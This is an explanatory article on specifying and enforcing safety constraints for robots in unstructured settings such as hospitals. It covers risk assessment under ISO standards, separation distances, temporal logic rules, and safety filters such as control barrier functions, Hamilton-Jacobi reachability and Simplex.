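# Specifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints for Robots in Open, Unstructured Environments

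## What safety constraints are and why open environments make them hard to write

In robotics, a safety constraint is a condition that a robot's state, motion or plan must satisfy whatever its task. For example, "stay half a metre away from people" is a safety constraint if it applies whether the robot is taking blood samples to the laboratory or doing any other task. In a factory, engineers can write most of these constraints before they switch the robot on, because the robot usually stays in one place, handles known parts and works behind a fence. In a hospital, a home or a street, robots meet objects, people and arrangements of objects that nobody listed in advance. A person or program must then work out what the robot may not do there, express it in a form that a machine can enforce, and keep it correct as the scene changes.

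### A delivery robot in a hospital

Hospital delivery robots carry medicines, specimens, supplies and instruments between wards, laboratories, pharmacies and storerooms. HCA Florida JFK Hospital already uses Relay Robotics robots on such routes, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) point out in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* that these robots share corridors and elevators with people, and that staff still have to load them, confirm receipt and rescue them when a trip fails.

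Suppose a hospital robot has to take specimens from a ward to the laboratory. On the way it meets a wet-floor sign, a corridor that is empty at night but crowded at visiting time, and a line of traffic cones across a side passage. It could drive past the sign and between two cones without touching anything, but it would be wrong to do either. These situations follow examples in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which tests a system called CORE in a simulated hospital and other environments.

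A robot's state is a list of numbers that describes it at a given moment. In CORE, the state consists of two coordinates for the robot's position on the floor and an angle for its heading. An action, or control input, is the next command to the motors. In CORE, it is a velocity and a turning rate, which the controller updates every tenth of a second. A model of the robot's motion, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), gives the next state from the current state xₜ and the action uₜ.

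A constraint divides the possible states into a safe set and a failure set. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motor racing, defines the failure set as every state x for which a margin function g(x) is less than 0, such as those in which the car has left the track or is touching another car. For the delivery robot, g could be the distance in metres to the edge of the wet area, positive outside the area, zero at its edge and negative inside. The safe set contains the remaining states, those for which g(x) ≥ 0. Where several constraints apply, the robot has to be in the safe set of each of them at once.

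The program that drives the robot towards the laboratory is the nominal controller. It may contain nothing about wet floors, so it can propose an action that takes the robot across one. A safety filter between the nominal controller and the motors can check each proposed action and change or replace any that would lead to a violation.

Context means the facts about a place, its people, its objects and earlier events that determine which constraints apply. A speed that endangers nobody in the corridor at midnight may be dangerous there at visiting time. Grounding means linking the words of a constraint to particular objects and regions around the robot. A robot cannot follow "Avoid the area around the wet-floor sign" until some component has found the sign in the camera image, determined how far "around" extends, and marked that part of the floor as unsafe.

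Much recent work uses large neural networks for parts of this job. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, follow written instructions and draft rules. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text, so an engineer can give it a camera frame and ask which parts of the floor are unsafe. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot motion. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) limits the term to systems that generate control commands themselves and excludes models that only pick a skill from a fixed list. A VLA typically serves as the nominal controller, while language models and VLMs can help produce the constraints.

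### From the requirement to the result

Much can go wrong between the protection people intend and what happens on the floor. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) separates the steps in a way that also applies to the wet-floor example. The requirement is that the robot must not skid into anybody. The encoded rule expresses this in a form a program can check, such as a one-metre ring around every wet-floor sign. The evidence is the data the program has for applying the rule, such as recent camera frames, depth measurements and a record of where the sign stood. The permitted action is the velocity command that passes the check, and the result is where the wheels actually go.

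Each step can fail even when the others work. The water may reach two metres from the sign, so a robot that stays outside the ring can still drive through the water. A cleaner may have moved the sign since the last frame. The floor may be more slippery than the motion model assumes, so the robot slides over the boundary after a command that should have kept it outside. As Tsai and colleagues stress, a passed check therefore shows only that the action satisfied one version of the rule, given the evidence available at one moment.

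Safety constraints are easier to write for a fenced factory cell mainly because the evidence they depend on is easier to get. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes in its technical manual how fences, interlocked gates and light curtains separate workers from a robot that runs automatically. In most circumstances, the robot automatically enters a safe state when somebody comes in. The system only needs to know whether a person has entered, and a switch on the gate can detect that. The rule can therefore simply forbid automatic motion while someone is inside, and the robot only has to stop if there is a breach. OSHA also notes that the robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same.

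Factory robots can still cause harm. ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells from the international standards body ISO (2025), applies to workplaces that admit only working adults. Even for these, ISO concedes that it cannot list every significant hazard, because applications vary too much. The standard excludes healthcare and any place open to the public, so a delivery robot in a hospital corridor falls outside it.

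The corridor has no gate switch. The program has to work out from images and distance measurements who is present, what the sign refers to and whether the cones form a line, and any of these readings may be wrong or out of date. Stopping is no longer a reliable response either. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A stop that allowed for the motion of the liquid took 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees. A robot that stops whenever it has too little evidence also needs people to come and free it. Siwek and Świetlicka simulated two robots based on 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. The robots took up 56.4 minutes of staff time per 100 beds per day for work such as loading, receiving, cleaning and recovery, and extra stops would add to that.

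### Physical and semantic constraints

Collision avoidance is the best-developed part of robot safety, but it does not cover the cases of the sign and the cones. Ravichandran and colleagues compared CORE with a filter that only avoided obstacles. In 30 simulated runs the nominal controller steered towards a place that the context ruled out, and the obstacle filter prevented none of the violations. It did no better on a real four-legged robot in a laboratory. The researchers had chosen tasks in which avoiding obstacles would not suffice, so the result does not measure how often such situations occur. Better obstacle detection would not have helped, because the gap between two cones is free space.

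*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between physical and semantic safety. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe subset of physical states, which is again the failure set. A semantic constraint depends on what things mean or are for, not only on their shape and position. The paper proposes a spectrum rather than a sharp line between the two, because breaches of semantic constraints also end in physical harm. Its two axes are how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes between the violation and the harm.

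Driving into a wall lies at the physical end. Positions and speeds determine whether it happens, and the damage occurs on contact. Serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, an example from Sinha and colleagues, lies at the semantic end. The geometry of plate and hand doesn't distinguish this from a harmless meal, and the reaction begins after the robot has served the food. The wet floor lies somewhere in the middle. The robot's software must interpret the sign, but after that the constraint is an ordinary region of floor, and a skid follows within seconds of entering it.

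Context dependence and delay often occur together, but not always. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a hot glass, which can look almost identical to a cold one. Handing it to a person is unsafe because of its temperature, which the camera may not show, yet the burn is immediate. The two are therefore better treated as separate difficulties. Context dependence makes a constraint hard to state and check, while delay makes a violation hard to notice in time to correct it and hard to trace afterwards. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, describes how a misread instruction or a wrongly identified object can cause damage only at a later contact, after several apparently successful steps. For this reason, the survey adds procedural safety (the right order and preconditions) and operational safety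 (not continuing autonomously when that is no longer justifiable) to the physical and semantic kinds. According to the survey, navigation typically lacks the contact with objects that makes manipulation difficult, so a delivery robot that only drives is one of the easier cases.

Sinha and colleagues consider a full list of semantic constraints infeasible, and say that even defining a state space for it is extremely difficult. The three numbers that describe the delivery robot don't include wetness, the purpose of a cone or a patient's allergies. An engineer can add such facts, but twenty yes-or-no facts already combine into more than a million situations, and the robot needs a way to establish each fact. One rule can cover many situations, so the engineer wouldn't have to write a million rules. The harder problem is that a relevant fact may be missing because nobody thought to include it.

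### Validity and viability

Tsai and colleagues name two conditions that can hold at first and later fail. Validity means that the active constraints express what safety requires in the present situation, taking into account what happened earlier. Viability means that the robot still has some way to satisfy those constraints, which it can lose even when they are valid.

Their example of lost validity is a household robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The active constraint requires the robot's arm to stay clear of the pitcher, which it can do throughout the task. Viability is therefore intact, but the cord still drags the pitcher off the table. Similarly, a delivery robot whose software treats each cone as a separate obstacle has many ways to obey its constraint, but the constraint does not protect anyone.

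*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates lost viability in a hospital. Stretchers come down a narrow corridor at 3.0 metres per second and fill its usable width. The constraint, not to collide with them, is the right one. But a robot that stops stays in their way, and one that retreats along the corridor cannot stay ahead of them indefinitely, because its top speed is 2.85 metres per second. It has to turn into a side room while a doorway is still within reach. In 100 test cases, the best of the filters that could escape only by retracing the route brought the robot safely to its goal 14 times. Two filters that could also use the side rooms, but always chose the smallest immediate correction, succeeded in 0 and 1 cases, apparently because they turned too late. The paper's proposed method, which favours the option that leaves the widest choice of actions, succeeded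 in 86.

"Viability" has an older, related meaning in control theory. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filtering, distinguishes the set of all states that satisfy the constraints from smaller sets within it in which the robot can remain, given the limits of its motors and brakes. The largest of these smaller sets is the viability kernel. The introduction uses "safe set" only for states in which the robot can remain, whereas Ravichandran and colleagues use it for all states that satisfy the constraints. The corridor robot in the stretcher simulations can brake at no more than 1.7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 2.4 metres to stop from full speed. If it is moving at full speed two metres from a wet patch that spans the corridor, it still satisfies the constraint but can no longer avoid violating it.

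The two properties also affect each other. If the software recognises late that a row of cones closes the side room, correcting the constraints makes them valid but may also remove the only escape. Tsai and colleagues argue this from thought experiments and ran no tests of their own, but corrections did come too late in 2 of CORE's 60 simulated runs. In those runs, the VLM missed a constraint at the decisive moments and supplied it only when the robot could no longer avoid the violation.

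### How a constraint comes about

Methods for producing constraints differ in how early somebody has to think of the hazard. An engineer can write a constraint by hand, as a distance, a speed limit or a logical formula, before the robot starts work. A program, often a language model, can translate a plain-language rule, such as "keep out of the isolation ward", into a formal constraint. A learning algorithm can derive a constraint from data, such as records of failures or demonstrations by people who avoided the danger. A language model can generate a set of written behaviour rules, called a robot constitution, from material such as pictures of real scenes and reports of injuries. A VLM can infer a constraint on the spot from the camera image, and only this method can respond to a particular sign that a cleaner put out five minutes ago without telling anyone.

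## Writing constraints by hand

Machine builders use an established procedure called risk assessment to foresee hazards, and ISO's robot standards build on it. The engineer describes the robot's purpose and where it will run, lists the hazards, rates each one and chooses protective measures. For a robot that moves by itself among people, many of these measures are conditions that software can check.

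### From a hazard to a checkable condition

For the hospital robot, the statement of intended use might read, "Carries closed boxes of up to 20 kilograms between wards and the laboratory, on level indoor floors, at up to 1 metre per second, in corridors open to patients and visitors." Each item affects which hazards the engineer analyses later. Specifying level floors means that nobody will work out whether the robot tips over on a ramp, and including visitors means that the analysis has to cover children. The engineer also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a child climbing on for a ride.

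The engineer can start the list of hazards from a checklist. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), usually called ISO 13482, has headings that include battery charging, the robot's shape, navigation errors, people who do not notice the robot, and incorrect autonomous decisions. The draft of its second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), defines a term that fits the wet floor. A "hazardous surface condition" is a state of the floor that creates an unacceptable risk, for example because a mobile robot can slip or roll over on it and injure someone.

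The draft rates risks by the severity of the harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. A collision at 1 metre per second could break a frail patient's hip, the corridor is full of patients, and someone with a walking frame cannot jump aside, so all three factors raise the rating. The same collision in a locked basement passage that only porters use would rate lower. The engineer uses the rating to determine how reliable the protective function must be. ISO 13849, a general standard for machine controls, grades this reliability from a to e, and grade d allows on average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. That figure does not measure whether the engineer chose the right rule for the function to carry out.

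The engineer then chooses measures in a fixed order of preference: inherently safe design, then safeguards, then information for the user. For collisions, the first choice is a light, slow robot with rounded edges, because it still protects people when every sensor fails. Sensors that slow or stop the robot come second. Warnings come last, and they are weak in a hospital corridor because visitors do not read the manual. For the wet floor, the engineer might choose tyres with more grip, then a zone the robot must not enter, then an instruction to cleaners to report wet floors to the robot's operator.

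A program still cannot check "keep out of wet areas". The engineer has to specify a quantity the robot can measure, a threshold, the period during which the condition applies and the response to a violation. For example, the robot must keep its outer edge at least 1 metre from any wet-floor sign its camera has detected in the past ten minutes, and brake if it comes closer. Each part of this condition is a judgement. Ten minutes, for instance, is a guess about how long floors take to dry. Engineers can compare their decisions with the example risk assessments for high-risk and low-risk mobile servant robots in ISO's guide to ISO 13482. They then have to test that the finished robot meets the condition.

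### What the standards and the law require

BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body, summarises the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. The robot must use sensors to stay within an operational space where it cannot harm people, stop safely when it senses an obstacle, and keep to a maximum speed that depends on its task. The manufacturer must also make wrong decisions by the robot less likely and limit the harm when one occurs. For example, BSI says a robot that carries a person should ensure that the passenger is correctly seated before it moves off. This example converts easily into a constraint, but for other decisions the manufacturer has to work out through its own risk assessment which choices would be wrong.

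The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, meaning mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. The second edition drops person carriers, extends the scope to professional service robots, and adds requirements on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. The new edition excludes medical devices, but a robot that only transports specimens appears to fit its scope. In June 2026, the final draft was going through formal approval at ISO.

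ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is a two-part standard for industrial robots. Neither part covers healthcare robots, but the standard matters here because industrial engineers have the longest experience of expressing hazards as numbers. According to the US standards institute ANSI, the 2025 revision makes explicit the requirements for functional safety (the reliability of protective functions) that had only been implicit, and the two parts together grew from 122 pages to 318. The revision also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous with a blade, so it makes little sense to call the arm itself safe. A "safeguarded space" may now be bounded by scanners and other sensors as well as physical barriers. ISO 25874, a working draft as of April 2026, would gather the requirements common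 to industrial and service robots.

Robots that have to balance need a different rule for stopping. A four-wheeled robot can cut power to its motors and stand still, but a two-legged robot that does the same may fall on somebody. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. The German company Neura Robotics told the newspaper that its 176-pound model first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to set requirements for such machines. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the project won approval in May 2025, with publication planned for about May 2028. In June 2026, the text was a committee draft out for consultation. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public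 access, so it would not cover a humanoid on a hospital ward even after publication.

Standards are voluntary, but in the European Union they give manufacturers a way to show that they comply with the law. Meeting ISO 13482:2014 can give a robot a "presumption of conformity" with the matching requirements of the Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026; official British memorandum in Department for the Economy, *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact*, 2026). The draft second edition of ISO 13482 has an annex that relates its clauses to the new regulation.

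A hand-written speed limit may rely on a camera system that uses AI to detect people. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the European Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to the memorandum, they will apply only where the AI serves as a safety component and the machine belongs to a category that requires assessment by an outside body. Some manufacturers in these categories can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. The British government expects that few machines currently meet both conditions. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machine makers have no equivalent AI-specific obligations in the meantime. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply, and that manufacturers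 may use the AI Act's standards until then.

### Keeping a distance from people

The best-known numerical condition for robots near people is the protective separation distance. It belongs to speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the robot slows or stops as they approach. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative industrial robots that ISO incorporated into the revised ISO 10218, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports. In simplified form, with constant speeds, it is

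S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + dₛ + c

The robot must stop before a person walking straight towards it can reach it. The first term is the distance the person covers, at speed vₕ, while the robot reacts (tᵣ) and then brakes (tₛ). The second is the distance the robot covers at speed vᵣ before the brakes act. The third, dₛ, is its braking distance. The allowance c accounts for measurement error in both positions and how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.

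Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The allowance is 0.2 metres. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres, and the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 while braking. With the allowance, S = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres. If d is the measured distance to the nearest person, the constraint is d − S ≥ 0, which has the same form as the margin function for the edge of the wet area.

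More than half of the 1.3 metres comes from the person's movement, so S depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. The usual figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards around machines. In its draft for service robots, ISO warns that anyone using that standard must consider whether its data fit the intended users, especially elderly people and children. A child running at 3 metres per second raises S to 2.0 metres. If water on the floor doubles both the braking time and the braking distance, S for the walking adult rises from 1.3 to 2.14 metres. An engineer who lists collisions and wet floors as separate hazards can therefore miss their combined effect.

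The calculation also shows why a robot has to slow down to pass people in a corridor. In a corridor 2 metres wide, a robot 0.6 metres wide and a person 0.5 metres wide can be at most 0.9 metres apart as they pass. At 1 metre per second, the robot would violate the constraint every time. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking force, it stops in 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres, and S falls to 0.78 metres, so it can pass. When visitors walk two abreast, it has to stop and let them by. The formula treats a stationary robot as harmless, which is reasonable beside a factory machine, but a robot that stops in front of an oncoming stretcher can cause harm by blocking its way.

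### Rules about order and time

A distance limit applies to one moment. Many rules also concern what happened earlier or what must happen next, such as "after you see a wet-floor sign, stay out until a member of staff confirms that the floor is dry". Engineers can write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL treats the robot's run as a sequence of steps, at each of which a statement such as "the robot is in the lift" is either true or false. Four operators are enough for most safety rules:

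- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.
- p W q, "p weak until q": either p U q is true, or p stays true for ever.

With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the wet-floor rule becomes G(sign → (¬enter W dry)). The rule uses W rather than U because U requires the confirmation that the floor is dry to arrive. With U, a robot that waited outside the wet area all night would break the rule if no one ever confirmed that the floor was dry, so its compliance would depend on the cleaner.

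"Always" and "eventually" rules also differ in when a violation can be detected. A robot has broken an "always stay out" rule as soon as it steps into the wet area, but no delay is long enough to prove that it has broken "eventually deliver the specimen", because it might still do so. Safety constraints therefore mostly take the "always" form, and a requirement to act needs a deadline.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic proposed in 2004, adds deadlines and measured quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities such as v ≤ 0.5, and its operators carry time intervals, so F[0,30] means "at some point within the next 30 seconds". An STL formula can also have a robustness score, which is positive if the robot satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The score's magnitude grows as the robot gets further from the boundary between the two, and a score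 of exactly zero doesn't show whether the robot satisfies the rule.

The score of an inequality is the margin by which it holds, so v ≤ 0.5 scores 0.5 − v. "Not" reverses the sign of a score. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.

The rule "within 2 metres of a person, move at 0.5 metres per second or less" can be written as G(d ≤ 2 → v ≤ 0.5). "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the score at a single moment is max(d − 2, 0.5 − v).

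| Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | d − 2 | 0.5 − v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 (violation) |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

A run of just these three moments would score −0.2, the lowest of their three scores. Programs called monitors can compute such scores while the robot moves, and planners can search for motions that raise them.

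The size of the score is harder to interpret than its sign, because the formula compares metres with metres per second. If the engineer divides each margin by its threshold, the first row gives −0.25 for distance and −0.4 for speed, and the score becomes −0.25. The robot still violates the constraint, but distance now determines the score instead of speed. A planner designed to raise the score might then back the robot away when the engineer meant it to brake.

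### How hand-written rules go wrong

A formula can be logically correct and still miss a case. The wet-floor rule does not cover a drink spilled a minute ago, because no one has put out a sign yet. The speed rule depends on the distance to a person the robot can detect, so it permits full speed past a closed door that someone is about to open. Engineers can add rules for both cases, but added rules also have cases they handle wrongly. For example, a rule that treats a row of cones as a barrier correctly closes the side passage, but it also closes a corridor where a cleaner has lined up spare cones along the wall.

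A rule can also pass every check because its condition never arises. "If the system detects a person ahead, brake" holds in any run where the system detects nobody. Social Europe describes an imagined forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The forklift still satisfies the rule according to the detector's record. Such runs can also get high robustness scores. A robot that drives at full speed through an empty corridor, never within 10 metres of anyone, scores at least 8 on the speed rule, far more than one that slowed properly for a patient. An engineer comparing average scores could mistake the empty corridor run for better evidence that the robot follows the rule.

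Recorded runs can satisfy a rule that limits the robot's speed when a person is within 2 metres just because nobody was recorded that close. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. To test for it, the engineer replaces the speed limit with something impossible, such as "if a person is within 2 metres, then 1 equals 2", and checks the runs again. If they still pass, nobody was recorded within 2 metres, and the runs provide no evidence about whether the robot obeys the speed limit. The engineer also needs an independent record of where people were, because the result is the same whether the corridor was empty or the detector missed someone.

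A threshold chosen for one site may not suit another. Suppose engineers at a hospital with wide corridors and dry vinyl floors limit a robot to 0.5 metres per second whenever somebody is within 2 metres. In a building with narrow corridors, somebody is that close nearly all day, so the robot rarely speeds up and staff will want a shorter distance. In a building with polished stone floors, the robot needs longer to stop, so 2 metres may already be too short. These assumptions aren't evident from the number alone, so it helps to write them down beside the threshold and check them at each new site. For industrial mobile robots, the US standard R15.08 assigns some of this work to the user in its third part, from 2026, which covers the user's responsibilities in the specific operating environment, according to ANSI.

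Rules that are each sensible can also contradict one another, and then no choice of threshold for a single rule will help.

### Accountability and the unfinished list

The strongest reason to write constraints by hand is that people can trace them. After a collision, an investigator can compare the recorded speed with the threshold, find the hazard it was meant to control, and see who rated that hazard and on what assumptions. The forklift driver in Social Europe's example has no such record and cannot tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system failed. However, if a neural network supplies the distance to the nearest person, the investigator may not be able to explain that distance, even though the rule itself is traceable.

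A written risk assessment also clarifies who is responsible for a mistake. ISO 13482 places its requirements on the manufacturer and supplier. BSI notes that a British court could use the standard as a benchmark of best practice after a serious incident, even if the company never claimed to follow it. Other governments may assign duties directly. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators.

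The method's weakness is its list of hazards. Part of the problem is delay, which faster standards committees could reduce. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), found that safety standards lag behind the technology. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM writes that existing standards were designed for static, isolated machines and overlook interaction with untrained users. The first edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014, and its replacement was still awaiting approval twelve years later.

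The drafters could not finish the list of semantic hazards, which Sinha and colleagues consider impossible to complete. According to its contents page, the 2024 draft gives about eight pages to robot motion and between one and two to autonomous decisions and actions, which roughly indicates how unevenly the work has advanced. The motion clauses can be detailed because robots tip over and collide in much the same way in every building, whereas what counts as a wrong decision depends on the ward, the patient and recent events.

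A safety measure can protect people from hazards nobody listed. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot builds wheeled robots that can push carts in hospitals, told the Wall Street Journal that they move at walking pace and lack a crushing grip. A robot like that can do only limited damage by force, whatever the reason for its mistake. This is why safe design comes before safeguards, and it probably covers a large share of physical accidents. But it does little to prevent harm that takes hardly any force. A slow, gentle robot can still deliver breakfast to a patient who must fast before surgery, carry a contaminated box out of an isolation room, or park in front of a fire door. An engineer who thought of one of these hazards could write a rule against it in a few minutes. Until then, the robot can pass every check on its existing rules without anyone learning that one is missing.

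## Enforcing constraints on motion and on plans

Constraints on a robot's motion need a safety filter to enforce them. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) names three popular ways to build one: control barrier functions, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and model predictive shielding, which simulates a backup manoeuvre before it accepts an action. All three let the nominal controller drive the robot while that is safe, so an engineer can put them behind a hand-written planner or a VLA. They differ in how early they intervene and what they make the robot do.

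### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF), written h(x), is a margin function such as the robot's distance to the edge of the wet area. A filter that reacted only when h reached zero would react too late, so a CBF filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The engineer chooses the decay rate α. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the water but not at all at the edge, where h = 0. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore stays in the set, a property called forward invariance.

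Suppose α is 0.25 per second and the robot drives straight at the water. Its approach speed is the rate at which h falls, so this speed can be at most 0.25h. The limit is 1 metre per second at 4 metres from the water, 0.5 at 2 metres and 0.25 at 1 metre. A robot that always drives at this limit halves its remaining distance every 2.8 seconds. Starting from 4 metres, it is still 33 centimetres from the edge after ten seconds.

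The filter also needs a way to turn an unsafe command into a safe one. Ravichandran and colleagues, like most users of CBFs, choose the permitted action that differs least from the nominal one. They write the robot's motion as dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u, where f describes how the state changes by itself and G describes the effect of the action u. At each step the filter then solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − uₙₒₘ‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

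Here uₙₒₘ is the nominal action, and ∇h is the gradient of h, which points in the direction in which h grows fastest. The left side of the constraint is dh/dt written in terms of the action. This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear. Computers solve small quadratic programs very quickly. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a CBF filter called AEGIS after a VLA that controls a robot arm. The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 1/47 of the time the VLA takes to propose the action.

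For example, a robot that can move in any direction is 2 metres from the water, and its nominal controller commands 0.8 metres per second towards the edge and 0.6 along it. The constraint caps the approach speed at 0.5, so the program reduces the 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the 0.6 unchanged. The robot bends its path along the edge instead of stopping. This simple barrier works less well for a robot that steers like a car, because turning the wheels does not immediately change its distance from the water. The filter therefore only slows the robot and leaves the steering to the nominal controller, so the robot may creep towards a wet patch that it could have driven around.

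Each additional constraint adds a condition to the program, and several together may leave no permitted action. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that a program with a single barrier always has a solution, because a robot that stands still satisfies the condition. But the action in their motion model is a velocity, so the modelled robot can stop instantly, while a real robot needs time to brake.

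### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Suppose the delivery robot can slow down by at most 0.5 metres per second squared. From 1 metre per second, it needs 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1 metre to stop. With α = 0.25, the speed limit tightens gradually enough that the robot never has to brake at more than 0.25 metres per second squared, which is within its ability. But an engineer who thinks the robot slows down too early might raise α to 2. The filter then permits 1 metre per second half a metre from the water. Even if the robot brakes fully from there, it crosses the edge at about 0.7 metres per second. Every command before it braked passed the filter's check, because the check doesn't account for the robot's braking limit.

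Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability avoids this by computing in advance the states from which failure is unavoidable. It takes a margin function, such as the distance to the water, and a motion model that includes the limits of the motors and brakes. From these it computes a value function V(x), the lowest margin the robot will reach from state x if its controller acts as well as possible and outside disturbances are as bad as possible. If V(x) is negative, those disturbances will drive the robot into the failure set whatever it does. Santos and colleagues call the set of all such states the backward reachable tube. It includes the failure set as well as some states that still satisfy the constraint.

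For the robot that drives straight at the water and can only brake, V is the distance to the water minus the braking distance. If the robot decelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared, V = d − v², where d is the distance in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. At half a metre from the water and 1 metre per second, V is −0.5 and the robot can't stop in time. At the same distance and half the speed, V is 0.25 and it can. A barrier function that depends only on position gives both states the same value.

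The filter built on V switches between two controllers. While V is positive, the robot follows the nominal controller. When V reaches zero, a safe controller chooses the action that keeps V as high as possible under the worst disturbance. In the braking example, the robot drives at 1 metre per second until it is 1 metre from the edge and then brakes fully, whereas the CBF filter with α = 0.25 begins to slow it at 4 metres. Switching late loses the least time, but the robot brakes hard and has no margin for delay. Santos and colleagues therefore switch slightly before V reaches zero. An engineer can also use d − v² itself as a barrier function, which slows the robot gradually and still keeps it within its braking limit.

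The disturbance can represent uncertainty about the robot as well as outside forces such as a gust of wind. If a wet floor could halve the braking force, the engineer can account for this by changing V to d − 2v², and the robot then has to begin braking 2 metres from the edge. In one simulation, Santos and colleagues allowed for an unmodelled drift of up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Their simulated robot also had a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, so the quadratic program could not use the easy solution of standing still, and the filter had to leave the robot room to turn.

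The main drawback of HJ reachability is how much computation it needs. The standard method calculates V at every point of a grid covering all the states. With 100 values for each variable, a robot with three state variables needs a million grid points, and one with six needs a trillion. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the result is then only as reliable as the approximation. For problems where nobody can write down the state, some researchers compute similar functions in representations learned from camera images.

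### Backup trajectories and trusted controllers

If a robot can find one safe way out of its current state, it does not need V for every possible state. Predictive safety filters, as Tsai and colleagues describe them, keep a backup trajectory for this purpose. At each step, the filter simulates the proposed action and searches for a continuation that satisfies all constraints and ends where the robot can safely remain, such as stopped outside the water. If the filter finds one, the robot carries out the proposed action and stores the continuation as its new backup. Otherwise, it follows the backup it already has.

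The same robot is moving at 1 metre per second, 1.15 metres from the water, and the filter runs a check every tenth of a second. After one more step the robot will be 1.05 metres away, and full braking from there takes 1 metre, so the filter accepts the step. The next step would leave only 0.95 metres, so the filter rejects it, and the robot follows the stored plan and stops 5 centimetres from the edge. The filter never has to calculate what would happen on the far side of the corridor or at other speeds, but it does have to run a search at every step while the robot moves.

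Runtime assurance uses a backup controller in place of a backup trajectory. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, combines an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them. For the delivery robot, the advanced controller might be a VLA. The simple one might follow the middle of the mapped corridor at 0.3 metres per second and stop for anything in front of it. At each check, the switch must hand over to the simple controller if waiting until the next check could leave it unable to keep the robot safe. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switch, which is feasible, and they can replace the VLA every month without repeating that work.

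Simplex is cruder than a CBF filter, which would trim a command that is slightly too fast. Simplex discards that command and everything else the VLA proposes until the switch returns control. Engineers usually require a larger margin for returning control to the VLA than for taking it away, because otherwise the robot could jerk back and forth between the two controllers at the boundary.

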